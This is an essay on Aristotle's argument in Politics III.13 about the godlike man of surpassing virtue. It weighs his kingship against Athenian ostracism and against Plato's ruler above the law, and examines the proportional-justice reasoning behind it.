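# The Godlike Man of Surpassing Virtue in Aristotle's Politics: Absolute Kingship or Ostracism

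## The Greek city, its kings and the practice of ostracism

The problem of the godlike man comes from the third book of Aristotle's *Politics*, a treatise on government from the fourth century BC. Aristotle imagines a person, or a handful of people, whose virtue and political capacity are beyond comparison with those of all the others in the city. Such a person, he writes, is like "a God among men". To count him as one citizen among equals would do him an injustice, and laws made for equals do not fit him. Greek cities sent away people who stood out too far, and Athens had a formal vote for this, called ostracism. Aristotle finds a kind of justice in the practice, but he balks at using it against a man who stands out for his virtue. He thinks nobody would say that a city should drive out its best man, and nobody could claim to rule over him either, which would be like claiming to rule over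 Zeus. He concludes that everyone should gladly obey the man and that he should be king for life. This is an odd conclusion for Aristotle, because in the same book he describes a citizen as someone who takes part in both ruling and being ruled, and it is hard to see how the others could take part in ruling under a king for life.

Scholars cite the passage as *Politics* III.13, 1284a3–b34. "III.13" is the book and chapter. The other numbers refer to the edition of the Greek text that August Immanuel Bekker made for the Prussian Academy of Sciences in the 1830s. The passage runs from line 3 of the first column (a) on page 1284 of that edition to line 34 of the second column (b). Modern scholarly editions and translations include Bekker's numbers, so a reader can find the same line in any of them.

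### The polis and its citizens

Translators render the Greek word *polis* as "city" or "city-state". A polis was a town with the farmland around it and a body of citizens who ran its affairs under their own laws. Raja and Sindbæk report in *Counting cities* that a research centre in Copenhagen counted 1,035 from the archaic and classical periods and left out perhaps 400 more for lack of solid evidence. Most were small. Hansen, in *Ancient Greek City-States*, treats Plataea, with about 1,000 citizens, as a medium-sized polis, and *Collections* (2023), a series of essays on ancient history, puts Plataea's whole population at five or six thousand. Athens was far larger, with 50,000 to 60,000 citizens, according to Hansen, when the Peloponnesian War began in 431 BC and about 30,000 in the following century. Over roughly the same period, Sparta shrank from some 8,000 citizens to 1,200. In places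 of this size, one very rich or very admired man could matter a great deal, and his neighbours would know who he was.

Citizens were a minority of the inhabitants. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no share in office. Watson (2010) quotes a textbook estimate that the adult men of Athens in 431 BC included 50,000 citizens, 25,000 resident foreigners and 100,000 slaves, so fewer than one man in three was a citizen. Aristotle came from Stagira in the north and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* (1998) recounts, lived in Athens as a resident foreigner, so he could never have voted in an Athenian ostracism.

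Aristotle defines a citizen as someone who shares in judging and in holding office (1275b18–21), and he counts a seat on a jury or in the assembly as an office without a fixed term. Living in the city does not make someone a citizen, since foreigners and slaves live there too, and neither does the right to bring a lawsuit, which a treaty can give to outsiders. Aristotle concedes that his definition suits democracies best. At Sparta and Carthage particular magistrates decide the lawsuits, so there he has to say that a citizen is whoever may hold such a post. In III.13, just before the godlike man appears, he says more generally that a citizen shares in ruling and in being ruled. A man whom nobody could properly rule meets only half of that definition. In the best constitution, a citizen is able and willing to do both for the sake of a life of virtue. Aristotle would exclude craftsmen and labourers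 from citizenship in the best city because he thinks their work leaves no room for virtue.

### Six constitutions and the kinds of rule

For Aristotle, a constitution (*politeia*) is the ordering of a city's offices, especially of the one with final authority. In III.6–7 he classifies constitutions by how many people hold that authority and whose good they use it to pursue.

| Who rules | For the common good | For the rulers' own good |
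|---|---|---|
| One | Kingship | Tyranny |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Many | Polity | Democracy |

"Polity" is a makeshift term, because Aristotle calls the good form of rule by the many *politeia*, the general word for a constitution. In III.8 he imagines a city where the rich are the majority, and concludes that oligarchy is rule by the wealthy and democracy rule by the poor, whatever their numbers; the rich just happen to be few everywhere. The top row matters most for the godlike man. Kingship is one of the correct constitutions, so rule by one person is not wrong in itself.

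Aristotle also distinguishes kinds of rule by the relation between the ruler and the ruled. A master exercises despotic rule over slaves, chiefly for his own benefit and only incidentally for theirs, since he loses a slave who dies. Tyranny is despotic rule over a city. Aristotle defends despotic rule over people he calls natural slaves, who supposedly cannot deliberate for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he offers no evidence that such people exist, and no argument for ruling them in the master's interest rather than their own. Political rule suits free people who are roughly equal. They take turns in office, and whoever holds it looks after the others' interests as they earlier looked after his. A citizen must learn to obey before he is ready to rule, just as a cavalry commander learns the job by serving under one.

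Like a statesman, a king rules free people for their good, but like a master, he rules permanently instead of taking turns. Aristotle compares him to the head of a household, who governs his wife and children for their benefit and does not expect to change places with them. In the opening chapter of the *Politics*, Aristotle argues that the roles of master, household head, statesman and king differ in kind, against people who think they differ only in the number ruled. Permanent rule by one person is then hard to justify among equals, so a defender of kingship has to find someone who surpasses other free people in the respect that matters.

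That respect, for Aristotle, is virtue. The Greek *aretē* is wider than the English word. Even a horse or a knife could have it, by being good at what horses and knives are for. In a person it is excellence of character and mind: courage, temperance, justice and practical wisdom (*phronēsis*), the ability to deliberate well about how to live and act. Aristotle holds that no one can have practical wisdom without good character, or good character without practical wisdom. In III.4 he says that ruler and subject both need the other virtues, though in different forms, but that practical wisdom belongs to the ruler alone, while the subject needs only true opinion. He compares the subject to someone who makes flutes and the ruler to someone who plays them. So a man who surpasses everyone in virtue is better than they are at governing, and he will not use that skill for his own profit. Taking "virtue"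 to mean private decency makes the case for his kingship seem much stranger than it is.

### Where kings still ruled

Most Greek cities had long been without kings when Aristotle wrote, but Sparta still had two at once, from two royal families. Aristotle calls their office a generalship for life. The Spartan kings were powerful officials under the law. They commanded the army on campaign and had charge of religious matters, but at home they could not put a man to death. The elders tried homicides, and other magistrates, the ephors, settled disputes over contracts.

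The king of Persia, by contrast, ruled an empire, and Aristotle remarks that he repeatedly crushed the Medes and the Babylonians when they remembered their former greatness. Aristotle says that kingships among non-Greek peoples give kings power close to a tyrant's. He grants that these kingships are lawful and hereditary, and that citizens guard the king, whereas a tyrant would need mercenaries. He explains their stability by claiming, without argument, that non-Greeks are more slavish by nature than Greeks.

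Aristotle knew monarchy at first hand from Macedon, the kingdom north of the Greek cities. His father was physician to its king, and Philip II later invited Aristotle to tutor the young Alexander. Soon after Alexander came to the throne, he completed the conquest of the Greek city-states and then invaded the Persian Empire. Aristotle returned to Athens at about this time and wrote, or at least worked on, the *Politics* there between 335 and 323 BC, when the self-governing polis he describes was already under a king's power. He was a close friend of Antipater, Alexander's viceroy, and had to flee the city when Alexander died.

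### Ostracism at Athens

In the sixth century Pisistratus, a popular leader and general, made himself tyrant of Athens, and his family held power until 510 BC. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, a history of the city's government that may be the work of a pupil, the reformer Cleisthenes introduced the law on ostracism as a precaution against men in high office, and particularly against Hipparchus, a relative of Pisistratus. The law dates from 508/7 BC or soon after, but the Athenians did not use it until 488/7, two years after they beat the Persians at Marathon. Hipparchus was the first man they ostracized. One ancient excerpt seems to date the law to this first use, which would remove the twenty-year gap. *Athenian ostracism and its original purpose* (Bryn Mawr Classical Review, 2023) reviews a book by the historian Marek Węcowski, who attributes the discrepancy to a corrupted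 text, and the reviewer agrees.

The procedure had two stages. Each year, in the sixth of the ten periods of the Athenian political year, the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. Nobody brought a charge against anyone. If the assembly voted yes, a second vote took place about two months later in the agora, the public square. Philochorus, an Athenian historian of the third century BC, describes it in a fragment included in John Paul Adams's collection of ancient testimonies at California State University, Northridge. The Athenians fenced off the square with barricades and left ten entrances, through which the voters came in by tribe. Each voter wrote a name on a piece of broken pottery, an *ostrakon*, and put it face down. The nine archons (the chief magistrates) and the council presided. The ostracized man had ten days to settle his affairs and then had to stay away for ten years.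 He kept his property and the income from it.

Scholars still dispute how many votes an ostracism required. Plutarch, in *Life of Aristides*, reports that the archons first counted all the sherds together and declared the vote void if there were fewer than 6,000. Philochorus writes instead that the man with the most votes needed at least 6,000 against him, a far harder condition to meet. Most modern scholars follow Plutarch, and *Pruning of the People*, a study of the practice, notes that the Athenians also required 6,000 voters for a grant of citizenship. Węcowski argues that there was no threshold and that later writers took the number from the assembly's rules. His reviewer finds this too speculative but agrees that the agora could hold far more people than the assembly's usual meeting place, so a total well above 6,000 is quite possible. The surviving sherds do not settle the question,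 because although one deposit contained 4,176 with Megacles' name, nobody knows how many others the Athenians threw away elsewhere.

After three years of expelling friends of the tyrants, the Athenians began to ostracize anyone who seemed too powerful for the good of the city. Ancient writers insist that this was not a punishment. Pollux, a second-century AD lexicographer, says in a passage that CSUN also prints that the man had committed no crime but had become a burden on the constitution, and that people held his *aretē* (virtue) against him. Pollux is a late source, but virtue is also what makes Aristotle hesitate over ostracism.

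Aristides, whom the Athenians ostracised in about 482 BC, best fits Aristotle's description of the man of surpassing virtue. People called him "the Just", a surname that Plutarch describes as kingly and godlike. His rival Themistocles spread the rumour that Aristides, by settling everyone's disputes in private, had made the courts useless and himself a monarch without a bodyguard. Plutarch thought the voters envied his reputation and called their envy fear of tyranny. He tells the story of an illiterate man who handed his sherd to Aristides without recognising him and asked him to write "Aristides" on it. The man's only complaint was that he was tired of hearing Aristides called the Just. Plutarch wrote some six centuries later, and the anecdote may be invented. There is better evidence that the Athenians recalled Aristides, along with everyone else they had ostracised, when Xerxes led the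 Persians against Greece.

Hyperbolus, the last man to be ostracised, in about 416 BC, had no such reputation. In Plutarch's *Life of Nicias* he is a disreputable politician who encouraged a vote in the hope that it would remove one of his two stronger rivals, Nicias or Alcibiades. The two joined forces and had their followers vote against him instead. The people were amused at first, then annoyed that a measure meant for great men had been used on a nobody, and they never used it again. The details are uncertain, since Plutarch knew another version, from Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus, in which Phaeax takes the place of Nicias, and a review of Węcowski's book cites a passage of Aristophanes that implies Hyperbolus was a leading politician himself.

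Węcowski's account of ostracism centers on the danger of starting a vote that one might lose. Only about a dozen ostracisms are close to certain, five of them within six years in the 480s. He suggests that the law worked mainly as a threat. Any politician might gain by having a rival expelled, but he could be expelled instead, so all of them did better to avoid the procedure and restrain their quarrels. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review calls the idea ingenious but objects that explaining how ostracism worked does not establish what Cleisthenes intended it to do.

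The Athenians never repealed the law on ostracism. The *Athenian Constitution*, written in the later fourth century, describes the assembly's business in the present tense and still includes the yearly question of whether to hold an ostracism. By the time Aristotle was working on the *Politics* in Athens, the assembly had been answering no for some eighty years.

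## Plato's ruler who stands above the law

The Athenians had stopped banishing their outstanding men, but Greek writers still argued about whether such a man should rule. Aristotle knew the argument firsthand from some twenty years in the school of Plato, the Athenian philosopher who developed it furthest. Others made a simpler case for a single ruler.

### The one best man

An early argument for rule by the one best man appears in Herodotus's *Histories* (translated by A. D. Godley, 1920). Writing in the fifth century BC, Herodotus reports a debate that seven Persian nobles supposedly held in 522 BC, after they had overthrown a usurper. He admits that some Greeks found the speeches incredible. One of the seven, Darius, compares democracy, oligarchy and monarchy, each at its best, and concludes that nothing can beat the rule of the one best man. He adds that the other two end in monarchy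 anyway. Oligarchs compete for first place until there is bloodshed and one man takes over. In a democracy, corrupt men band together until a champion of the people stops them and becomes king.

Otanes, who wants to give the government to the people, has already attacked Darius's starting point. He thinks monarchy cannot stay at its best, because absolute power would change even "the best man on earth". In his view, having everything makes a king insolent, and envy is in human beings from birth, so the king comes to resent his best subjects and favour the worst. Otanes would fill offices by lot and make officials answer for what they did. In Herodotus's account, the four who have not spoken side with Darius. Otanes then withdraws, wishing neither to rule nor to be ruled, on condition that he and his descendants never be subject to the new king. Darius has offered no way to identify the one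 best man, and the others agree to give the throne to the man whose horse neighs first at sunrise, which is not a test of merit.

In *Nicocles or the Cyprians* (George Norlin's translation, 1928), written in the fourth century, Isocrates has a king in Cyprus argue for monarchy. The king argues that monarchies give the highest reward to the best man, the next highest to the next best, and so on, while oligarchies and democracies treat everyone who shares in government alike, which helps the worthless. He also points out that well-run oligarchies appoint a single commander with full powers for serious enough matters. Aristotle also thinks that shares in office should follow merit. But Isocrates' king is describing how he would reward his subjects, which a king could do well without having earned his own position.

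In Xenophon's *Cyropaedia*, a largely fictional life of the founder of the Persian Empire, Cyrus believes that nobody has a right to rule unless he is better than his subjects. He sets them an example of piety, fairness and self-control, and never dines until he has worked up a sweat. He grants that written laws improve people, but he regards a good ruler as "a law with eyes" because a ruler can both give orders and see who breaks them. Cyrus also thinks a ruler should cast a kind of spell over his subjects. He wears Median dress, which hides any bodily defect and makes the wearer look taller. If a king can make himself look superior in this way, his subjects will find it hard to judge how superior he really is.

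### Ruling as a kind of knowledge

"Better" means several things at once in these writers, including self-control, good judgement and success in war. Plato narrows it to knowledge of how to rule. In his *Statesman*, in Harold Fowler's 1925 translation, the main speaker is a visitor from Elea, a Greek city in Italy, who argues that kingship is a science, the knowledge of how to direct human beings. A government is therefore right if its rulers know how to rule, regardless of their number, their wealth, their subjects' consent or their respect for written law. The visitor's young companion says that a city of a thousand men would not produce fifty first-rate draughts players, let alone fifty kings, so they agree to look for right rule in one man, or two, or very few.

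The visitor compares the ruler to a doctor. People call a man a doctor whether or not they consent to his treatment and whether or not he follows written rules, because he has the art and uses it for his patients' health, even when he cuts or burns them. Likewise, rulers who really have the science may purge the city by killing or banishing citizens, send some away to found colonies, or bring in new ones, provided that they act justly and leave the city better than it was. This gives the power of banishment to the man who stands above the city, whom an ostracism would have sent away.

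The young man accepts everything except government without laws, which he calls a hard saying. The visitor replies that people and their actions differ and nothing in human life stays still, so no simple rule can be best for everyone at all times. He compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody question his orders, even when someone has thought of something better. Legislators write general laws, as athletic trainers set one exercise for a whole class, because a general rule suits most people and nobody can sit beside each person all his life and tell him what to do.

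The visitor compares the lawgiver to a doctor who goes abroad and leaves his patients written instructions in case they forget. The doctor comes back early and finds that a change in the winds has made a different treatment better. He would look ridiculous if he refused to alter the prescription because he had written it down. The visitor thinks it equally ridiculous to forbid a lawgiver with real knowledge, or another like him, to change the laws when he is present.

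Most people, the visitor says, would let a man improve the laws only if he persuaded the city first. He answers with a doctor who forces a patient to accept the right treatment, contrary to the written rules. The patient may complain of many things, but he cannot say that the doctor made a medical mistake. But a surgeon can operate correctly on someone who refused and still wrong him, so Plato also claims that in politics a mistake in the art and an injustice are the same thing. A ruler who forces people to act more justly than before has made no such mistake, so he has done them no wrong. The argument depends mostly on this claim, and anyone who thinks that free people are entitled to be consulted, as well as to be governed well, will reject it. Aristotle gives the entitlement to be consulted considerable weight in his account of political rule, in which free people take turns ruling.

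### Law as second best

The visitor does not want ordinary rulers to behave like this. He imagines a city whose people have become convinced that doctors take bribes to kill their patients and that captains abandon passengers on shore, so they put both trades under public control. In an assembly where anyone may speak, they vote on how to treat diseases and sail ships, and they have the resulting rules carved on slabs. Each year the city picks officials by lot to treat the sick and command the ships by these rules, and a court later tries them for any departure. Anyone who does research into medicine or navigation risks prosecution as a babbling stargazer who corrupts the young. Fowler notes that this plainly refers to the trial of Socrates, Plato's teacher, whom the Athenians put to death in 399 BC. The young man says that such a system would ruin every art and make life unendurable.

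The visitor thinks an official who breaks the rules without knowledge, for money or as a favour, is worse. The laws at least rest on long experience, and careful advisers persuaded the people to adopt them. So a city without a true statesman does best to forbid anyone to break its laws, on pain of death. The visitor describes such cities as imitations of the one that knowledge governs. They imitate the true statesman best by keeping to the laws they have, because he changes laws when he knows something better, and people without his knowledge would copy the change without having his reason for it.

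On this account the best ruler and the worst can look alike, because a tyrant also sets the law aside and says that he is doing what is best. Unlike the true king, he acts from desire and ignorance, but his subjects may not find that out until it is too late. According to Plato, all the lesser constitutions exist because people refuse to believe that anyone could hold such power without harming whomever he chose. The visitor thinks they would welcome the true king if he appeared, although he argued earlier that their consent makes no difference to his right to rule. But cities do not produce a man who is plainly superior in body and mind from birth, as a hive produces its ruler, so people have to come together and write laws.

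The visitor then divides rule by one, by a few and by many according to whether the rulers keep the law, which gives six constitutions. (Aristotle also has six, but he divides them by whose good the rulers pursue.) A single ruler can do the most good and the most harm, so monarchy is the best of the lawful constitutions and the worst of the lawless ones. Democracy splits power into small shares and can do little good or harm, so it is the worst of the lawful constitutions and the best of the lawless ones. Plato makes rule by knowledge a seventh constitution, apart from the others "as God is set apart from men". Aristotle describes his man of surpassing virtue in very similar words, as "a God among men".

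### What a mortal would do with the power

In the *Statesman*, a ruler with the right knowledge can do no wrong. In Plato's *Laws* (translated by R. G. Bury, 1926), a late dialogue about founding a colony in Crete, the main speaker, an Athenian, does not share this confidence. He says that people without laws would live like the most savage beasts, and he gives two reasons. The first is that it is hard to see that the art of politics must look to the common interest, and that individuals also do better when the common interest comes first. The second, which is much like what Otanes had said, is that a man who does see this will not keep to it once he controls the city and answers to nobody. His mortal nature will drive him to grasp at pleasure and avoid pain until he has filled himself and the city with evils.

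The Athenian would exempt a man from law if one were ever born, by divine favour, with a nature equal to the task (875c–d). He would need no laws over him, because no law is more powerful than knowledge and reason should not be subject to anything. At present such a nature exists nowhere "except in small degree". People must therefore choose law, the second best, even though it states general principles and cannot foresee every case.

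So the exceptional ruler of the *Laws* must have the knowledge and be immune to temptation. Aristotle's man of surpassing virtue has both qualities by definition, at least when he takes office. Later in Book III, Aristotle asks whether the best man or the best laws should rule, and part of that question is whether such a man would keep them.

Earlier in the *Laws*, Plato tells a myth about rulers whom power could not spoil (713c–714a). During his reign, the god Cronos, father of Zeus, knew that no human being could have unchecked control of human affairs without becoming arrogant and unjust. So he gave the cities kings from a nobler race, the daemons, who stood between gods and men. People treat their animals the same way, since nobody puts an ox in charge of oxen or a goat in charge of goats. Under the daemons, human beings had peace, order and justice.

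Bey notes in *Cyrus Among the Centaurs* that the image of the king as a shepherd was widespread in Greek culture, usually as a way of describing a king's duty to protect his people. Plato takes it more literally than most. A shepherd is a different kind of creature from his sheep, and by the same reasoning even a very good man is the wrong kind of creature to have complete power over other men. The Athenian concludes that cities without daemons to rule them should obey reason, the immortal part of human beings, and call its arrangements law. He would give the highest offices to the citizens who best obey the laws, and he calls these officials servants of the laws. He still sees a use for a monarch with wisdom and self-control, who could reform a city faster than anyone else by setting an example, but only to start a well-governed city, whose officials would afterwards serve the law.

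When Aristotle compares his godlike man to Zeus, he gives a human being the place that Plato keeps for the daemons.

### Reluctant philosophers and spirited soldiers

Plato had earlier been more hopeful about human rulers. In his *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), the main speaker, Socrates, designs a city with three classes: rulers, soldiers, and farmers and craftsmen. The rulers and soldiers together are its guardians. His most famous proposal, which he expects people to laugh at, is that cities will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers become kings or the present kings take up philosophy in earnest (473c–d). By philosophers he means people who love the truth and can grasp what justice or beauty is in itself, while others know only particular just acts and beautiful things.

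Once such people have seen the truth, they would rather go on contemplating it than govern, so Socrates says that the city's founders must compel them to return and rule. His companion Glaucon objects that this wrongs them by forcing them to live a worse life than they could. Socrates answers that the law aims at the happiness of the whole city, not of any one class. He adds that these philosophers are indebted to the city because it bred and educated them to be like king-bees in a hive, whereas philosophers who spring up by themselves in other cities have no such debt. The *Republic* thus relies on education to produce the superior ruler who, according to the *Statesman*, does not arise in cities by birth. The philosophers are to govern in turn and spend most of their time in study. Socrates counts their reluctance in their favour, because people who have something better to do than hold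 office will not fight each other for it.

Aristotle attacks this scheme in Book II of the *Politics*, and two of his objections bear on kingship. The first (1264b6–15) is that Plato makes the same people rule always. Aristotle says this often causes trouble even among people of no standing, and will cause more among high-spirited men trained for war. Plato cannot avoid permanent rulers, because in the story Socrates wants the citizens to believe, God mixes gold into the souls of some at birth, silver into others, and bronze and iron into the rest, and the gold does not move from one person to another. Plato's philosophers do take turns among themselves, but the soldiers without gold in their souls never get a turn, and they have the weapons. Aristotle is worried here about how those who are left out will react, and he does not deny that some people are better fitted to rule than others.

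The second objection (1264b15–23) is that Plato deprives the guardians of happiness while claiming to make the whole city happy. Aristotle replies that a city cannot be happy unless at least some of its parts are. Happiness differs in this way from evenness, he says, because an even number can have odd parts, as ten is the sum of three and seven. He asks who in the city is happy if the guardians are not, since the craftsmen surely are not.

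Aristotle's objection is not entirely fair, because Plato has Socrates answer this complaint in Book V, and Aristotle does not mention the answer. Socrates says that the guardians live better than Olympic victors, and that only a childish idea of happiness would make one of them want to take everything in the city for himself. The objection is stronger against the plan for the philosophers, whom Plato describes as leaving a better life for a worse one when they take office.

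Both objections seem to apply to Aristotle's own proposal to make the godlike man king for life, since even Plato's rulers took turns within their class. The king's subjects are free and may be just as spirited as Plato's soldiers. And if holding office is part of a good life for the citizens of the best constitution, a king for life deprives them of that part. The scholar P. A. Vander Waerdt reads Aristotle's theory of kingship as a reply to Plato. Any such reply has to explain why these citizens would gladly obey a man who never gives them a turn, and how they could be happy if they did.

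## Politics III.9–13: how a theory of fair shares produces the godlike man

Aristotle treats political office as a good that a city distributes among its members, and he asks what makes one person's share fair relative to another's, whereas Plato bases the ruler's right to govern on knowing how to do it. Aristotle spends most of the five chapters answering people who want power for their own class. The godlike man appears near the end, as a case that Aristotle's answer has to cover.

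### What each person contributes

Aristotle says in III.9 that everyone agrees justice means equal shares for equals and unequal shares for unequals. People disagree about who is equal to whom, and they judge this badly because they are judging their own case. The rich are superior in wealth and conclude that they are superior in everything, while democrats see that all citizens are equally freeborn and conclude that they are equal in everything.

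The principle that both sides accept is proportional equality. Keyt (1985), in *Distributive Justice in Aristotle's Ethics and Politics*, writes it as an equation between two ratios:

worth of A ÷ worth of B = value of A's share ÷ value of B's share

If A is worth twice as much as B, A's share should be worth twice B's. This formula does not specify what counts as worth. It gives an oligarchy if the standard is wealth and a democracy if it is free birth, because no citizen is more freeborn than another and so all the shares are equal.

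To find the right standard, Aristotle asks what a city is for, and answers that it exists for the sake of a good life and noble actions. If people had formed it to make money, the oligarchs would be right, since a partner who put one mina (a hundred drachmas) into a fund of a hundred minas should not draw as much as the partner who put in the other ninety-nine. If it existed for bare survival, slaves and animals could form one. Defence and trade are not its purpose either, because the Etruscans and the Carthaginians have treaties about both, yet are not fellow citizens. Even if Corinth and Megara stood so close that their walls touched, they would still be two cities. Citizens of a real city care what sort of people their fellow citizens are, and not only, as allies do, whether the other side keeps the agreement. The largest share in the city therefore belongs to those who contribute most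 to the good life and noble actions, ahead of people who have more money or better ancestors but less political virtue.

Keyt doubts that this argument succeeds. Aristotle reaches his answer by eliminating other possible aims of the city, but he leaves out conquest, which he elsewhere calls the aim of Sparta and the Cretan cities. The sophist Lycophron, whom Aristotle quotes, thought law was only a mutual guarantee of rights, so he would not have granted that a city is more than an alliance. And Aristotle cannot name one actual city that pursues the good life as he defines it. Keyt thinks Aristotle would reply that a city with a lower aim is defective, as a deformed animal is a defective member of its species. A reader who rejects that reply can also reject the godlike man's claim to rule, because if a city exists only to protect people and their property, outstanding virtue does not give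 anyone a correspondingly strong claim to rule it.

### The many at the feast

In III.10 Aristotle considers giving final authority to the many, the rich, the good, the one best man or a tyrant, and finds something wrong with each option. Offices are honours, so if the good always hold them, everyone else goes without honour, and if the one best man holds them, even more people go without. That objection applies to the godlike man too, and Aristotle leaves it unanswered for now.

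In III.11 Aristotle defends the many with what scholars call the summation argument. People who are not outstanding individually may together be better than the few best, just as a feast with many contributors can be better than a dinner paid for by one person. Each has some share of virtue and practical wisdom, and when they meet they become like one man with many feet, hands and senses. The many also judge music and poetry well, because some understand one part and some another, and together they understand the whole.

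Plato had compared the statesman to a doctor, whose patients are not qualified to correct him. Aristotle considers the objection that only doctors can judge a doctor's work, and so only experts should elect officials or call them to account. He answers that in some arts the maker is not the best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and the guest judges the feast better than the cook.

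Aristotle does not think the argument works for every crowd, since some people, he says, hardly differ from animals. Even a suitable crowd should only deliberate, judge, elect officials and review their conduct, as the Athenian lawgiver Solon had arranged, because an ordinary man alone in high office is likely to make mistakes or commit crimes. According to *Aristotle's "Certain Kind of Multitude"* (2015), such a crowd needs military virtue, which citizens acquire by serving in the army, and *sunesis*, the good sense to judge other people's advice. Riesbeck points out in *Aristotle on Political Community* that even a multitude fully able to run its city can lose its claim if someone among them would run it far better.

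Scholars disagree about why the shared feast is better. The more common view, held by Waldron in *Aristotle's multitude* (2009) and Ober in *Democracy's Wisdom* (2013), is that it is a potluck, where guests bring different dishes just as citizens bring different points of view. Waldron says he means to exaggerate the importance of the passage. Melissa Lane, in *Claims to rule* (2013), and Daniela Cammack think the feast is better because many people can pay for more than one person can. On their reading, a crowd outdoes the few because it has more virtue in total.

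Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, sets out the evidence for each side. Aristotle's word for the shared feast, *sumphorētos* ("brought together"), usually describes meals with several dishes, and in III.15 he contrasts such a feast with a "simple" one. In III.11, however, he contrasts it with a dinner at one person's expense and says nothing about how many people cooked. Christopher Bobonich objects to Lane that expense does not make a feast good. Hatzistavrou finds a better version of her idea, in which a crowd with more virtue makes fewer mistakes, just as a bigger budget leaves food to spare when a dish burns. But he favors diversity because of Aristotle's remark about poetry, where different people judge different parts. Riesbeck agrees. He grants Lane that the same argument works for money, where only the amount matters, but he thinks people of ordinary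 virtue could outdo an exceptional person only by contributing different things. Risse (2001), in *The Virtuous Group*, accepts that virtue does not add up as money or votes do, and complains that Waldron never explains how an assembly comes to have virtue its members lack.

The remark about poetry is hard to explain by quantity alone, so the diversity reading seems better for III.11. If the many win by adding up their virtue, they can overtake even a godlike man by becoming more numerous, but if they win by variety, they lose their advantage to a man who has all the qualities they have piecemeal. Aristotle says that good men differ from ordinary ones in just this way, as a painted figure combines features scattered among real people. Hatzistavrou adds that the "few best" of III.11 cannot be godlike men, because by definition nothing surpasses a godlike man's virtue. He takes the few best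 to be the best soldiers among citizens who are mostly good soldiers.

### Flutes, height and a million dinners

In III.12 Aristotle returns to the standard of worth. He argues that if superiority in any good thing counted towards office, a man could claim office for his height or complexion. He gives the example of handing out flutes, where the best flutes should go to the best players, because people of good family will not play any better for having them. This holds even if the best player is far inferior in birth and beauty, and even if each of these is a greater good than flute-playing, by a wider margin than his lead over the other players in skill.

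Keyt draws two tests from the example. A quality counts only if it contributes to the work, and it entitles someone to a particular job only if it fits him for that job. A flute-maker contributes to the concert and deserves part of the proceeds, but his carpentry does not entitle him to play. In Keyt's account, philosophical wisdom likewise contributes to the good life for which the city exists but does not fit anyone for office. Aristotle's outstanding man therefore needs good character and practical wisdom, but not the grasp of eternal truths that Plato required of his philosopher-kings.

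Aristotle adds a more abstract argument. If every superiority counted, it would have to be possible to weigh any good against any other. Suppose that a certain amount of height were better than a certain amount of virtue. Then some other amount of height would be exactly equal to that virtue. In Keyt's version of the absurdity, some number of good dinners, say a million, would be worth as much as a good man. Aristotle concludes that height and virtue are incommensurable, so no exchange rate between them exists, and that only qualities which help to make up a city can support a claim to office. A city needs free people and wealth to exist at all, and it needs justice and courage to live well. (Where most manuscripts have "military virtue", a few have "political virtue", which Riesbeck prefers.)

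### Each claim leads to one ruler

Several groups therefore have a reasonable claim, and Aristotle compares their claims in III.13. The rich own more of the land and are generally more reliable in contracts. The nobly born are citizens in a fuller sense, and better ancestors are likely to have better descendants. The virtuous have justice, which is the virtue of living with others and brings the other virtues with it. The many, taken together, are stronger, richer and better than the few.

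If any one of these claims were a sufficient reason for rule, it would justify rule by one man or a very small group. If wealth entitles the rich to rule the poor, then a man richer than all the other rich should rule them as well. By the same reasoning, a man of better family than the other nobles should rule them, and the best man in an aristocracy should rule his colleagues. If the people should rule because they are stronger, then one man stronger than the people should rule instead. Aristotle concludes that none of these grounds strictly justifies ruling everyone else. An oligarch who would refuse to obey the richest man in the city does not believe that wealth alone confers the right to rule. The many can also make the same claims against any small group, because together they may well be richer and better.

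The difficulty arises for virtue too, but there Aristotle accepts the result instead of giving up the principle. He repeats that a citizen shares in both ruling and obeying, then describes the one person against whom the many's usual argument fails. Riesbeck thinks this exception strengthens the many's case in normal times, since it shows how extraordinary a man would have to be to defeat it.

### No longer part of the city

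Aristotle supposes that there is one man, or a group too small to make up a city, whose virtue and political capacity are beyond comparison with everyone else's. Keyt explains that a few such men would be joint kings, while enough of them to make up a city would form an aristocracy and take turns ruling. Virtue and political capacity are both required, which rules out a kind and honest man with no gift for government as well as a brilliant politician of bad character.

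Aristotle says that such a man is no longer part of the city, because the city would do him an injustice if it counted him as the equal of people so far below him. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, he "may truly be deemed a God among men". In Keyt's more cautious version, he is in all likelihood *like* a god. Under either translation, he can still be a human being.

The city also cannot make laws for him. Aristotle argues that legislation concerns people who are equal in birth and capacity. Men of this kind have no equals, so there is no law for them, and they are themselves a law. Plato's visitor from Elea had reached a similar conclusion for a different reason, that no general rule can fit every case.

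Aristotle says that anyone who tried to legislate for men of surpassing virtue would be ridiculous, and would probably get the answer that the lions gave the hares in a fable by Antisthenes, a follower of Socrates. The hares had been demanding equality for all in the council of the animals. Aristotle assumes his audience knows the lions' answer, which Vander Waerdt, in *Kingship and Philosophy in Aristotle's Best Regime*, gives as "where are your claws and teeth?" The fable does not suit the argument very well, because the lions appeal to force, as a bully could, while Aristotle's man is supposed to have justice on his side.

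### How much better would he have to be?

An example with invented numbers shows why Aristotle says "no comparison" instead of "much better". In an imaginary city of 1,000 citizens, each has one unit of virtue, and virtue is the only standard of worth. A newcomer joins them with either 50 units, 2,000 units, or a virtue that is incommensurable with theirs.

| | 50 units | 2,000 units | Incommensurable |
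|---|---|---|---|
| His fair share of office | 50/1,050, about 5% | 2,000/3,000, or two-thirds | No fraction exists |
| Does he surpass the other 1,000 combined? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does he surpass a pair made up of himself and one other citizen? | No, they have 51 | No, they have 2,001 | Addition cannot settle it |

Numerical political shares have a precedent in Aristotle, in whose work Tangian (2026) finds a mathematical model of weighted voting. Keyt suggests that a Greek oligarchy could have matched power to wealth by giving a man who was twice as rich either twice as many votes or twice as long in office. If the city divided time in office by virtue, the newcomer with 2,000 units would govern for eight months of the year and the others for four, but if it divided votes that way, he would have 2,000 out of 3,000 and win every time. Under either system, the others are entitled to a third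 of what there is to distribute, so proportional equality does not justify excluding them altogether.

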